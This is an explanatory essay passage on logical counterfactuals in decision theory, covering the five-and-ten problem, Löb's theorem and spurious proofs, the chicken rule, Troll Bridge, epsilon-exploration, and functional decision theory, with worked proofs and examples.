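The other program is the agent.

```
Agent:
    for a limited time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if Agent returns 5, Universe returns x, and
         if Agent returns 10, Universe returns y"
        (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
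    if a proof turns up in which x is more than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can use quining, a standard programming trick, to refer to the full text of both programs. The agent can therefore prove things about itself in the same way it proves things about the universe.

The agent takes the $10 by default and switches to the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays more. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 doesn't pay more.

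*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains why someone might write a program like this. A realistic agent can rarely prove that an option is the best one, so it seems more practical to give it a fallback and let it look for a provable improvement. The paper also describes an agent that avoids the problem by taking any action it can prove will reach a fixed target, such as getting at least $7. This agent only needs a proof about the action it takes, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem has to compare two actions and so also needs a sentence about the one it rejects.

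### What "if" means to the program

In the agent's logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore true whenever A is false, and logicians then call it *vacuously true*. So if the agent returns 5, both "if Agent returns 10, Universe returns 10" and "if Agent returns 10, Universe returns 0" are true.

An action counterfactual can't work like this, because it is supposed to describe what the action would lead to. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) points out that the truth of the vacuous sentence doesn't depend on any relationship between the universe and agents that take the action.

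Lewis's account doesn't help here either, because it relies on the closest possible world in which the agent returns 10. The agent's output follows logically from its program, so if it returns 5, there is no possible world in which the same program returns 10. A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a *counterpossible*, and Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover them.

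### Löb's theorem

The proof that misleads the agent depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and for stronger systems that include it.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture, to show why Löb's theorem is surprising. The claim "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true" seems to express only modest trust in mathematics. But if a system could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis were false, the system could then prove something false.

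So a system usually can't prove "if P is provable, then P" unless it can already prove P. The agent makes an exception possible because it acts on the proofs it finds. For certain sentences about the agent, finding a proof would lead it to act in a way that makes the sentence true.

### The proof, line by line

Let P be the sentence "if Agent returns 5, Universe returns 5, and if Agent returns 10, Universe returns 0".

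1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof in which x is 5 and y is 0.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
4. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
6. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
7. Everything so far follows from the text of the two programs, so the system can prove it too. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
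8. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
9. P really is provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The reasoning is valid, though it sounds circular, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating the second half of P as a statement of what it would get if it took the $10. Read this way, it is a *spurious counterfactual*, a false claim that an action would turn out badly, derived from the fact that the agent will not take that action.

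The same argument doesn't work in favour of the $10. Readers worried that it would, in which case the agent would have to return both numbers, in the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material. Let Q be the sentence "if Agent returns 10, Universe returns 10, and if Agent returns 5, Universe returns 0". A proof of Q would not make the agent return 10, because the agent returns 10 only if it fails to find a proof that favours the $5. To show that it would fail, the system would have to show that it can't prove contradictory things, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So the argument for Q doesn't reach the step "if Q is provable, then Q".

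The agent therefore has no general preference for smaller sums. Suppose we changed its last two lines to return 10 if it found a proof in which y is more than x, and 5 otherwise. A proof of Q would then make Q true, and the same self-fulfilling reasoning would lead the agent to take the $10. One reader objected that nothing has gone wrong, since the program wasn't written to maximize anything and runs exactly as written. Demski answers that someone unaware of spurious proofs could easily write such a program by accident, and that someone once seriously proposed something like it.

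### How long does the search have to be?

If the agent stops searching before it reaches the shortest proof of P, it finds nothing and takes the $10, so in this problem a shorter search leads to a better result.

It is less obvious that a longer search is enough to find the proof. Löb's original theorem is about proofs of any length, while the agent stops searching at a limit. P also describes the agent, whose program includes that limit, so raising the limit changes P. Each time the limit is raised, proving the new P might still take a longer search than the new limit allows.

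Critch proved a version of the theorem that covers limited proof searches. Let P(k) be the sentence about an agent that considers proofs of up to k characters. If the system can prove that, for every k, a proof of P(k) within the limit would make P(k) true, and if it can check its own proofs fairly efficiently, then it can prove P(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof of P(k) has a fixed part and a part that grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k. Raising the limit from a thousand characters to a million adds only three digits to k, so the limit soon exceeds the proof's length.

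Critch studied a case in which the same mechanism has a good result. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their proof-search limits are high enough. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. Self-fulfilling proofs can evidently do good as well as harm, so Löb's theorem alone doesn't explain why an agent takes the $5. The problem comes from using such proofs to evaluate an action that the agent then doesn't take.

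### Would it help to try short proofs first?

We could seemingly remove the agent's bias towards one answer easily, by writing an agent that searches for any proof of what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and then takes the action that pays more. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this agent takes the $10, because the universe's two lines make it very easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10 and taking the $5 pays $5.

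It works because that universe is so simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) considers adding a long, complicated computation to the branch that pays $10, without changing what it pays. A genuine proof about the $10 then has to work through the computation, but a spurious proof doesn't, since it only needs to show that the agent doesn't take the $10. The genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one first.

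Slepnev adds that if the complicated branch paid 0, the agent might make the right choice for the same bad reason. Its behaviour would then not reveal the faulty reasoning.

Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help. In Slepnev's main example, a second program searches specifically for a proof that the worse action is best and gives it to the agent, which acts on a proof only after verifying it. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent verifies it and takes the worse action.

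Benson-Tilsen shows that the order of the search can mislead an agent even in the simple universe. This agent has an imaginary device that tells it whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. Then it takes the action with the higher recorded payoff, and we can suppose that it takes the $10 if they are equal. Benson-Tilsen's general result then gives these choices:

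| First payoff it tries for the $10 | First payoff it tries for the $5 | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or 10 | the $5 |
| 0 | 0 | the $10 |
| 5 or 10 | any | the $10 |

Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If it were provable that the agent won't take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get 0" would be provable too, because it would be vacuously true. The agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent won't take the $10.

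This argument works only if the agent knows its own search order. Otherwise the agent can't infer "I will find that proof before any other" from "a proof exists". Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous. The danger is easy to overlook because programmers usually choose a search order for speed and don't expect it to affect which sentences are true.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where an informal conjecture of Garrabrant's fails. The conjecture was roughly that a shorter proof is a sign of a genuine counterfactual, though an imperfect one. In this universe, option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while option 2 pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if it finds a proof that option 1 would pay 10.

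Peano arithmetic is consistent, as practically all mathematicians believe, so we would naturally say that option 1 would pay 10. Yet there is a fairly short proof that if the agent takes option 1, it gets 0. Suppose it took option 1 and got 10. Then it must have found a proof that option 1 pays 10. Arithmetic can also prove that the agent took option 1, by retracing the search, so it can prove that the agent got 10. Since option 1 pays 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, arithmetic can then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can do. But if arithmetic is inconsistent, option 1 pays 0, which contradicts the assumption that the agent got 10.

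The agent takes option 2 and gets 5. If its search has a limit, arithmetic can also prove the opposite and more plausible verdict, that option 1 pays 10, but only with a proof too long for the agent to find.

According to the page, the problem is that the short proof goes from the agent's act back to the search that must have caused it. This is backtracking, and it changes the payoff, as with the counterfeit bill.

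### The woman and the program

The woman with the two bills also makes an absurd prediction about the option she rejects, but she would reject the $5 even without that prediction. The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing. Without that proof, it would have taken the $10 by default.

The program is also worse off than the man with the counterfeit theory, because a bank clerk could correct his belief about a piece of paper. The program already has a complete and accurate description of the universe, including the line that pays 10 for returning 10. No further fact would refute P, because P is true. More time to think would not help either, since it would only confirm that the proof is valid.

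The program could avoid taking the $5 by ignoring its own source code and calculating what the universe would pay *any* agent that returned 10. But as Demski points out, this assumes a boundary between agent and universe that an embedded agent doesn't have. Benson-Tilsen adds a practical reason for wanting agents to reason about themselves, since they could then recognize copies of themselves and take the copies' behaviour into account.

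### Does it help to be unsure of the hardware?

People often reply that no real machine could be certain of its own behaviour, because its hardware may fail even if it knows its program perfectly. It would therefore assign a probability slightly above zero to taking the $10, and could work out what taking it would bring without dividing 0 by 0.

Demski and Garrabrant think this often fails to solve the problem. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the spurious proof for the 95% of cases in which it does. And a small probability makes the counterfactual well defined without making it reasonable.

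They imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It might go right if a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, damaged its circuits, but the damage would also make it insane and lead to many other bad things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10, but an agent with damaged circuits goes on to do 100 worth of harm. If the agent only ever goes right because of damage, the expected value conditional on going right is 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent goes left.

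The figure of −90 correctly describes what happens when such agents go right, but only damaged agents do. A healthy agent would get 10 by going right, yet it never does because it expects −90. The estimate is the same whether the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a thousand or one in a billion, because conditioning on going right leaves only the cases where the ray has struck. As in the cold bath example, the choice and the harm have a common cause, which here is the damage. The bather could learn from a population in which some people with weak hearts bathed anyway, but no undamaged agent has ever gone right, so the records contain nothing to correct the estimate.

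In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a reader proposes a subtler kind of uncertainty, in which the agent always allows an infinitesimal chance, smaller than any positive real number, that it will do something else. It therefore never treats a proof about its own action as final. Garrabrant replies with a case in which two agents with the same program each choose between $5 and $10, and a checker pays them both nothing if they choose differently. Each agent disregards proofs about its own action, but it can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its *twin* takes the $5, in which case taking the $10 would pay nothing. It can also prove that the two will match, in which case taking the $10 would pay $10. If the program takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, and this is what makes the proof about the twin succeed.

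This reply depends on what the agent does when its proofs conflict, and Garrabrant assumed an unhelpful default. Still, the reply shows that blocking proofs about "me" isn't enough when the agent can reach the same facts under another description of itself.

### Learning by taking the other option at random

Garrabrant also distinguishes being unsure whether one will take an action from sometimes taking it. An agent that never takes the $10 has no good grounds for being unsure whether it will. Sometimes taking the $10 gives an agent real evidence of what that action pays.

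*Epsilon-exploration* makes an agent do this. The agent usually takes the action it thinks best, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks one at random. Suppose ε is 2% and the agent chooses between the two bills 1,000 times. It will choose at random about 20 times and take the $10 in about 10 of those. Each time it receives $10, which should end any belief that taking the $10 pays nothing.

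The agent must not be able to tell in advance when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could conclude that taking the $10 earns $10 on exploratory rounds and still believe it earns nothing on ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Exploration is risky because some actions can't be undone. An agent that tries every action will eventually switch itself off. Garrabrant mentions that an agent could instead explore extremely rarely and learn from simulations in which its random numbers had come out differently. But this assumes that nothing else in the world responds to what the agent does in those simulations.

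A more basic problem is that random exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal even when she could get away with it, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the applicant and the goods she could steal are worth 50 (the numbers are invented).

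| What kind of guard she is | Does she get the job? | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Never steals | yes | 100 |
| Honest, but steals once at random | yes | 150 |
| Steals whenever it pays | no | 0 |

The interviewer can't foresee a random theft, or may not think a single lapse is worth punishing. So whenever the guard explores by stealing, she is 50 better off. If she learns from this that stealing leaves her better off and makes a habit of it, the next interviewer sees that she tends to steal and turns her down.

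The guard's data were accurate. A random theft is a real intervention because a coin toss, rather than her character, decides whether it happens. It correctly measures what one theft causes when the interviewer's opinion stays the same. Garrabrant remarks that giving an agent a true source of randomness in effect lets it follow causal decision theory. That would be exactly right for the cold bath. But even a causal decision theorist should object to the lesson the guard draws, because she tested single thefts and used the results to choose a policy. If she adopts the habit before the interview, the habit causes her to lose the job.

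### An agent that knows it isn't exploring

The post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes a way to test how well an agent handles these difficulties. In each problem, the agent starts with accurate probabilities for everything relevant, including its own behaviour. It then receives an observation, which may include information about the world or about whether the agent is about to explore.

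For each action, the agent has to state what it expects to happen if that action occurs. The set-up usually selects the action with the highest expected value according to those statements, but occasionally selects an exploratory action instead. A good agent gets high payoffs and accurately describes what follows from the action that occurs.

One simple agent ignores the observation. Because it sometimes explores, every action has a nonzero probability at the start, so it can use ordinary conditional probability. It does reasonably well, but it would take today's $10 bill even if it observed that the bill was a forgery.

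A more sophisticated agent takes the observation into account. But if the observation also reveals that it isn't exploring, the actions it doesn't favour now have a probability of zero, so it is back to 0/0 and can't evaluate what would happen if it took them. The post doesn't offer a solution, but suggests that finding an agent that does well here would probably teach us something about how to construct good counterfactuals.

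However, the accuracy test can only check statements about actions that occur. An agent could describe the $10 correctly on rounds when it knows it is exploring. On all other rounds, it could say that taking the $10 would pay nothing, take the $5, and correctly predict that it would get $5. All the statements the test can check would be true, and only the agent's low payoff would show that something was wrong.

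In the discussion below the post, one commenter calls exploration a hack. Another asks why nearly all programs for playing slot machines then rely on it. The first answers that a gambler who will play many rounds has good reason to try each machine, because what she learns helps her in later rounds, but that in a one-off choice exploration only keeps each option's probability above zero. This commenter would prefer a theory that uses the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking, when it could still find a good argument for any option.

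That seems closer to how people choose. The woman with the two bills doesn't need to have once taken a five at random to know that she would have $5 if she took this one.

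## Which formal methods try to recover the human answer?

People usually treat a choice as open until they have made it, but the program in the five-and-ten problem does not. It proves that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and the proof works only because the program won't take the $10. One way to fix the program is to ensure that it can never prove that it won't take a given action.

### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

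Under the *chicken rule*, also called "playing chicken with the universe", an agent that proves it won't take some action must take that action at once. The agent resembles Askell's rebel, who does the opposite of whatever the machine forecasts, except that the agent makes its own forecasts.

An agent that follows the rule and reasons in a consistent system can't be misled about the $10. Suppose it proved "if I take the $10, I get $0". It can easily prove "if I take the $10, I get $10" from the universe's program. Both sentences can be true only if it doesn't take the $10, so it can prove that it won't. The rule then makes it take the $10. The system could retrace these steps and prove that the agent takes the $10. A consistent system can't prove both that the agent takes the $10 and that it doesn't, so the misleading proof can't exist. The agent finds only the genuine proofs, that the $10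 pays $10 and the $5 pays $5, and takes the $10. It must search slightly longer for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about payoffs, or it might miss the proof that triggers the rule.

A consistent agent never has to obey the rule, because the situation that triggers it never arises. But the rule still prevents the agent from proving that it won't take a particular option. This is a formal version of the weak thesis that Rabinowicz described, on which a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The woman with the two bills doesn't need such a rule, because she can be certain that she will take the $10 and feel no urge to grab the $5.

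Leong, in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, objects that an agent can learn too much about its choice without proving anything about the choice itself. He imagines an agent that pictures a number only just before selecting it. Brain scans might let it prove that it will picture a 5. It also knows that if it selected 10, it would have pictured a 10. So if it supposes that it selects 10, it gets a contradiction, from which it can prove any payoff. A reliable predictor could cause the same problem.

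This objection seems to fail against an agent that searches thoroughly. Such an agent can combine "I will picture only a 5" with "if I selected 10, I would picture a 10" to prove "I won't select 10", so the chicken rule applies. The objection does work against an agent that runs out of time before that step. Leong's broader complaint is harder to answer. He calls the rule "a hack" because it avoids one contradiction without explaining how to work out what an action would lead to.

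### The troll and the bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads an agent to make the wrong choice. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but better than being blown up. In the simplest version, the troll checks whether Peano arithmetic, the system in which the agent reasons, is consistent.

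| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| The agent wades | 0 | 0 |

This is essentially the puzzle from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with a story added and a larger penalty. Since arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, the bridge is safe. Yet an agent can prove that crossing would end in an explosion. Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule, otherwise takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if there is a tie. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

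1. Suppose that T is provable, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Since T makes crossing look worse than wading, only two things could have made it cross. Either it proved that it wouldn't cross, and the chicken rule took over, or it also proved that crossing pays +10.
3. If crossing provably pays both −10 and +10, then the agent provably doesn't cross. So in both cases arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
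4. Arithmetic can also retrace what the agent did and prove that it does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if T is provable, T is true. Arithmetic can prove this too, because it follows from the text of the programs.
7. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves T.

The agent finds the proof of T and wades through the stream. Demski objects to how certain the agent is about what would happen on the bridge. It ought to be unsure, but it reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across. He doesn't mind that it refuses to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

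A version with probabilities makes the mistake more serious. This agent is certain of whatever it can prove, and it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and wades if the expected values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the zero-probability rule made the agent cross. Suppose again that T is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so only that rule could make it cross. If it did, the troll would blow up the bridge, so T is true. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of T.

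The agent is certain that crossing would get it −10, so it can't take the sensible risks we would expect it to be capable of taking. If it were 99% sure of crossing for a good reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski points out that the same argument works if the payoff from the explosion is only −0.000001. The agent still wades, even though crossing would then be a good bet with just a one-in-a-million chance of success.

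The result does not depend on the agent's habit of wading when there is a tie. If the agent crosses instead, the troll can count ties as another dumb reason, and the proof works as before.

"If I crossed, my logic would have to be broken" has the same form as "I'd have to be blind!" In both cases, the reasoner imagines an act it is going to reject and infers a defect that would explain the act. The woman's thought is harmless because bad eyesight doesn't change what a $5 bill is worth, but the troll punishes the defect that the agent infers. The agent's reasoning is also circular. Crossing would show that its logic is broken only because a sound agent of this design refuses to cross, and a sound agent refuses only because of what crossing would show.

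One commenter thinks the reasoning is perfectly sane, and Demski grants that it isn't obviously pathological. It is certainly correct for an onlooker, because anyone who knows the program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. Similarly, a friend who hears that the woman took the $5 can reasonably suspect that she misread the bill. The agent's mistake is using this onlooker's inference to decide what to do.

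A reply in the comments on *Troll Bridge* uses chess to explain what is wrong with this reasoning. A player who considers an odd move shouldn't think, "Only a lunatic would play this, so I'd play the rest of the game like a lunatic and lose." She can't tell whether the move is crazy until she works out where it leads if she keeps playing sensibly. Otherwise, a move could look crazy only because she avoids it, and she would keep avoiding it for that reason. The reply concedes that this principle doesn't get the agent across the bridge. The principle implies only that the explosion isn't a legitimate prediction of what crossing would lead to.

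Random exploration doesn't help either, because the troll can treat a random crossing as a dumb one. Demski also describes an agent that learns from experience and gets better at judging mathematical claims. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He leaves out the details of that argument. A simpler program that learns only from rewards and proves nothing can avoid the problem. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

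The chicken rule causes problems whether an agent follows it or not. Without the rule, an agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which Demski thinks are much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. With it, the agent has a possible reason for crossing that it could have only if its logic were inconsistent, which makes the troll's threat effective.

### Changing the answer instead of the act

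The woman with the two bills can imagine concluding "I'll take the five" without imagining that her eyes or wishes were different. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes something like this into a rule. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, much as 7,336 is the output when a calculator adds 6,288 and 1,048. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

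The difference from causal decision theory is where the agent intervenes. With V for the value of the outcome and E for its expected value:

- Causal: E(V | do(my act = A))
- Functional: E(V | do(the output of my decision function = A))

An intervention on the act changes only what the act causes. An intervention on the output also changes whatever else depends on the same function. If two reliable calculators on opposite sides of the world add the same numbers, neither affects the other, but we can't sensibly imagine that one of them gives a different correct answer. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of how the person decides, so the graph looks like this:

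```
                   +---> the prediction ---> contents of closed box
decision function -+
                   +---> what she takes
```

Changing the output also changes the prediction, so functional decision theory favours taking only the closed box, with the same expected payoffs as evidential decision theory. But it doesn't treat every correlation this way. The strength of a person's heart doesn't depend on the calculation that decides whether she takes a cold bath, so the probability that her heart is strong stays at 0.5, and she should not take the bath.

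The theory also gives the ordinary answer about the two bills. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar example, with a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a rational person picked up the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually picked up the $100, then picking up the $1 instead would have left her poorer. In the theory, her decision function would have had the same inputs but a different output, and that output doesn't affect whether such a man is nearby.

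However, a calculation can't give a different answer from the same inputs, so functional decision theory needs counterpossibles, which are conditionals that suppose something logically impossible. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that any procedure that chooses well must somehow be handling counterpossibles, because it has to consider answers it can't give.

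Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people handle the questions the theory needs "fairly well". People can often tell when somebody is predicting them, and can think about how their actions bear on those predictions.

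This is weaker support than it seems. A mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, so she is exploring something possible as far as she knows. Someone who is still deciding is in a similar position, but the woman who already knows she will take the $10 has to suppose something she knows to be false. People also disagree about what to do when there is a predictor, as the letters to *Scientific American* showed. The human example suggests that some workable shortcut exists, but not what the shortcut is or whether it gives one right answer when a predictor is involved.

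An agent would also need a graph showing what depends on the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has one, and say that how to construct it may be the theory's largest open problem. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss one approach based on such graphs and another based on searching for proofs.

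Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any good model of what it means to suppose something impossible. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician can suppose that there is one and accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory's suppositions worked like this, anything would follow from "my function outputs 'both boxes'". The closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Applied to the two bills, this kind of supposition would imply that the woman would have nothing if she took the one she rejects, which is the five-and-ten problem again.

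Schwarz also asks how much else would be different if the function gave another answer to this problem. It might give other answers to other problems too, and an agent might then choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Under this supposition, the agent would also presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false, so its probabilities would no longer follow the usual rules.

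Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible. But the woman may well infer that the kind of person who takes $5 when she could have $10 is blind. To prevent this, we would still have to say which of her characteristics stay the same.

Functional decision theory also gives some advice that few people would accept. Schwarz imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory tells him to have children, even though he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

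Yudkowsky and Soares give an example where the theory's advice looks better. A man is dying in a desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, he has nothing to gain by paying. But if he is the sort of person who wouldn't pay, he can't honestly promise to, and she will probably leave him behind. Causal decision theory tells him to keep the money, but functional decision theory tells him to pay, and many people agree. So people's judgements don't consistently favour either theory, which makes it hard to argue that functional decision theory simply describes how people think.

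### Putting someone else in your place

An adviser can easily tell a stranger what would happen if she took the $5, because the answer doesn't depend on the adviser's own habits. In *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, Leong distinguishes two ways to use a decision theory. An agent that knows it follows the theory uses the theory both to choose and to predict its own choice, which can leave it with only one possible action. Someone outside the problem can use the same theory to compare different agents, including some that choose badly, so they can consider an agent that takes the $5 without contradiction. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* proposes that agents could gain this advantage by treating themselves, or copies of themselves, as external agents.

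A program can do this by testing simple substitutes for itself:

```
Universe(program):
    if program returns 10, return 10
    if program returns 5, return 5

Agent:
    work out Universe("always return 5")
    work out Universe("always return 10")
    return the number that got the higher result
```

The agent finds that one substitute gets $5 and the other gets $10, so it returns 10. Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because the agent can work out what "always return 5" does without proving anything about itself or knowing what it will do. The woman seems to think in a similar way when she treats herself like Alexei with his video game.

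But the programmer has given this agent a universe with a blank where the agent goes. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on where the programmer puts such blanks. If the only blank is for whatever takes the boxes, the predictor still examines the original agent. A substitute that takes both boxes then gets $1,000 more than one that takes only the closed box, whatever the prediction was. If there is a second blank inside the predictor, the predictor examines the substitute instead, and a substitute that takes only the closed box gets the million. The method therefore can't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, because the programmer has to settle it when placing the blanks.

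Demski and Garrabrant make the general objection that Emmy has to separate herself from everything else, and that this separation is "most of the work". An agent inside the universe sees only what happens with itself there, so it can't observe how the universe would respond to a different agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a similar change to their own theory, in which an agent asks how well it would do with various other decision functions and then imitates the best one. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem studied the agent's real function. For the prediction to change with the substituted function, the agent has to imagine the predictor acting as if the real function behaved differently, so it still needs a counterpossible.

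Substitutes also lack the agent's reasons, which matter when someone else responds to those reasons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with chocolates, mutual cooperation wins three each and mutual defection wins one each. Suppose the opponent is a program that reads the agent's code and cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. The agent tests "always cooperate" and gets nothing, because the opponent defects, then tests "always defect" and gets one chocolate. It therefore defects, although a program that cooperated on condition that its opponent did so would have won three. A troll that inspects the reasons for crossing creates the same problem, because a program that always crosses has no reasons to inspect.

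An agent could also keep its place in the problem and forget some of what it knows about itself. If it forgets enough, both actions are consistent with its remaining beliefs, so it doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. But it isn't clear what it should forget. Forgetting that she will take the $10 isn't enough for the woman, because she could work it out again from her good eyesight and her liking for money. If she also forgets one of those facts, she may conclude that someone who takes the $5 can't see, or doesn't care about money. To keep both facts and still leave the choice open, she has to ignore how they affect her choice. This is equivalent to cutting arrows in a causal graph, and she still needs to know which ones to cut.

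### Is there a correct answer to find?

Perhaps these methods fail because there is no exact fact about what would have happened, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. "Heap" is still a useful word, and "what would happen if" may similarly depend on habits that work well in everyday life but conflict in strange cases. This would fit how easily people switch between holding the past fixed and backtracking.

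*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) goes further and argues that nobody changes the world by deciding. On this view, what feels like a choice is the discovery of which possible world one lives in. The paper proposes listing the possible worlds with their payoffs and seeing which kind of agent does best, instead of constructing counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor rules out any world in which a person takes both boxes and gets the $1 million. That leaves two worlds, one in which she takes only the closed box and gets $1 million, and one in which she takes both and gets $1,000.

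That is an appealing way to treat a perfect predictor, but in other problems the list hides an important assumption. The post also considers a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and raises their risk of fatal cancer from 1% to 99%. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the smoker, while not dying of cancer is worth $1 million. The post concludes that smokers do better, which is true only if the lesion is almost equally common in the worlds where the agent smokes and the worlds where she doesn't. A difference of about 0.1 percentage points would outweigh the $1,000. Since the lesion makes people want to smoke, we would expect a much bigger difference, unless we have already assumed, as a causal decision theorist would, that her choice should not count as evidence about the lesion.

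The method also does little for an agent that already knows what it will do. The five-and-ten program can prove which action it takes, which leaves only one world on its list and nothing to compare it with. To restore the world where it takes the other action, the program has to know what that action would have paid.

Demski and Garrabrant think the puzzle remains even if counterfactuals are subjective and agents simply invent them, because intelligent agents in the real world still do *something* to make decisions. Even if the woman invents her answer about the $5, that answer is useful, while the program's answer costs it $5.

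*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) takes the subjective view more seriously. Demski compares it with probability theory, which requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1 but leaves open how likely rain is. Similarly, we might let agents have almost any counterfactual beliefs and look for the few rules those beliefs must follow. One such rule is that if an agent believes B would lead to A, and B then happens, A must happen too. An agent that thinks the $10 would pay nothing can therefore find out it is wrong by taking the $10.

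This freedom is enough to let an agent cross the troll's bridge. The argument for the explosion depended on the assumption that if the agent proved crossing would yield −10, it would have no sensible reason to cross. But if its counterfactual beliefs don't have to follow its proofs, it can still expect +10 and cross for that reason, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

The rule is too weak by itself, though. The man who thinks he would reach for the $10 only if it were counterfeit never breaks the rule, because he never takes the $10. Demski wants a stricter rule for a different reason. He argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that guarantee it a loss. But an agent that uses its conditional expectations is following evidential decision theory, and it refuses to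 cross the bridge.

Demski's solution requires the two kinds of expectation to agree about the real world but allows them to differ within a supposition. In reality, both expectations for crossing are +10. If the agent supposes it has proved that crossing would yield −10, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. It would then cross and get +10 even within the supposition. The proof of the explosion therefore fails, so in reality the two expectations never differ and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

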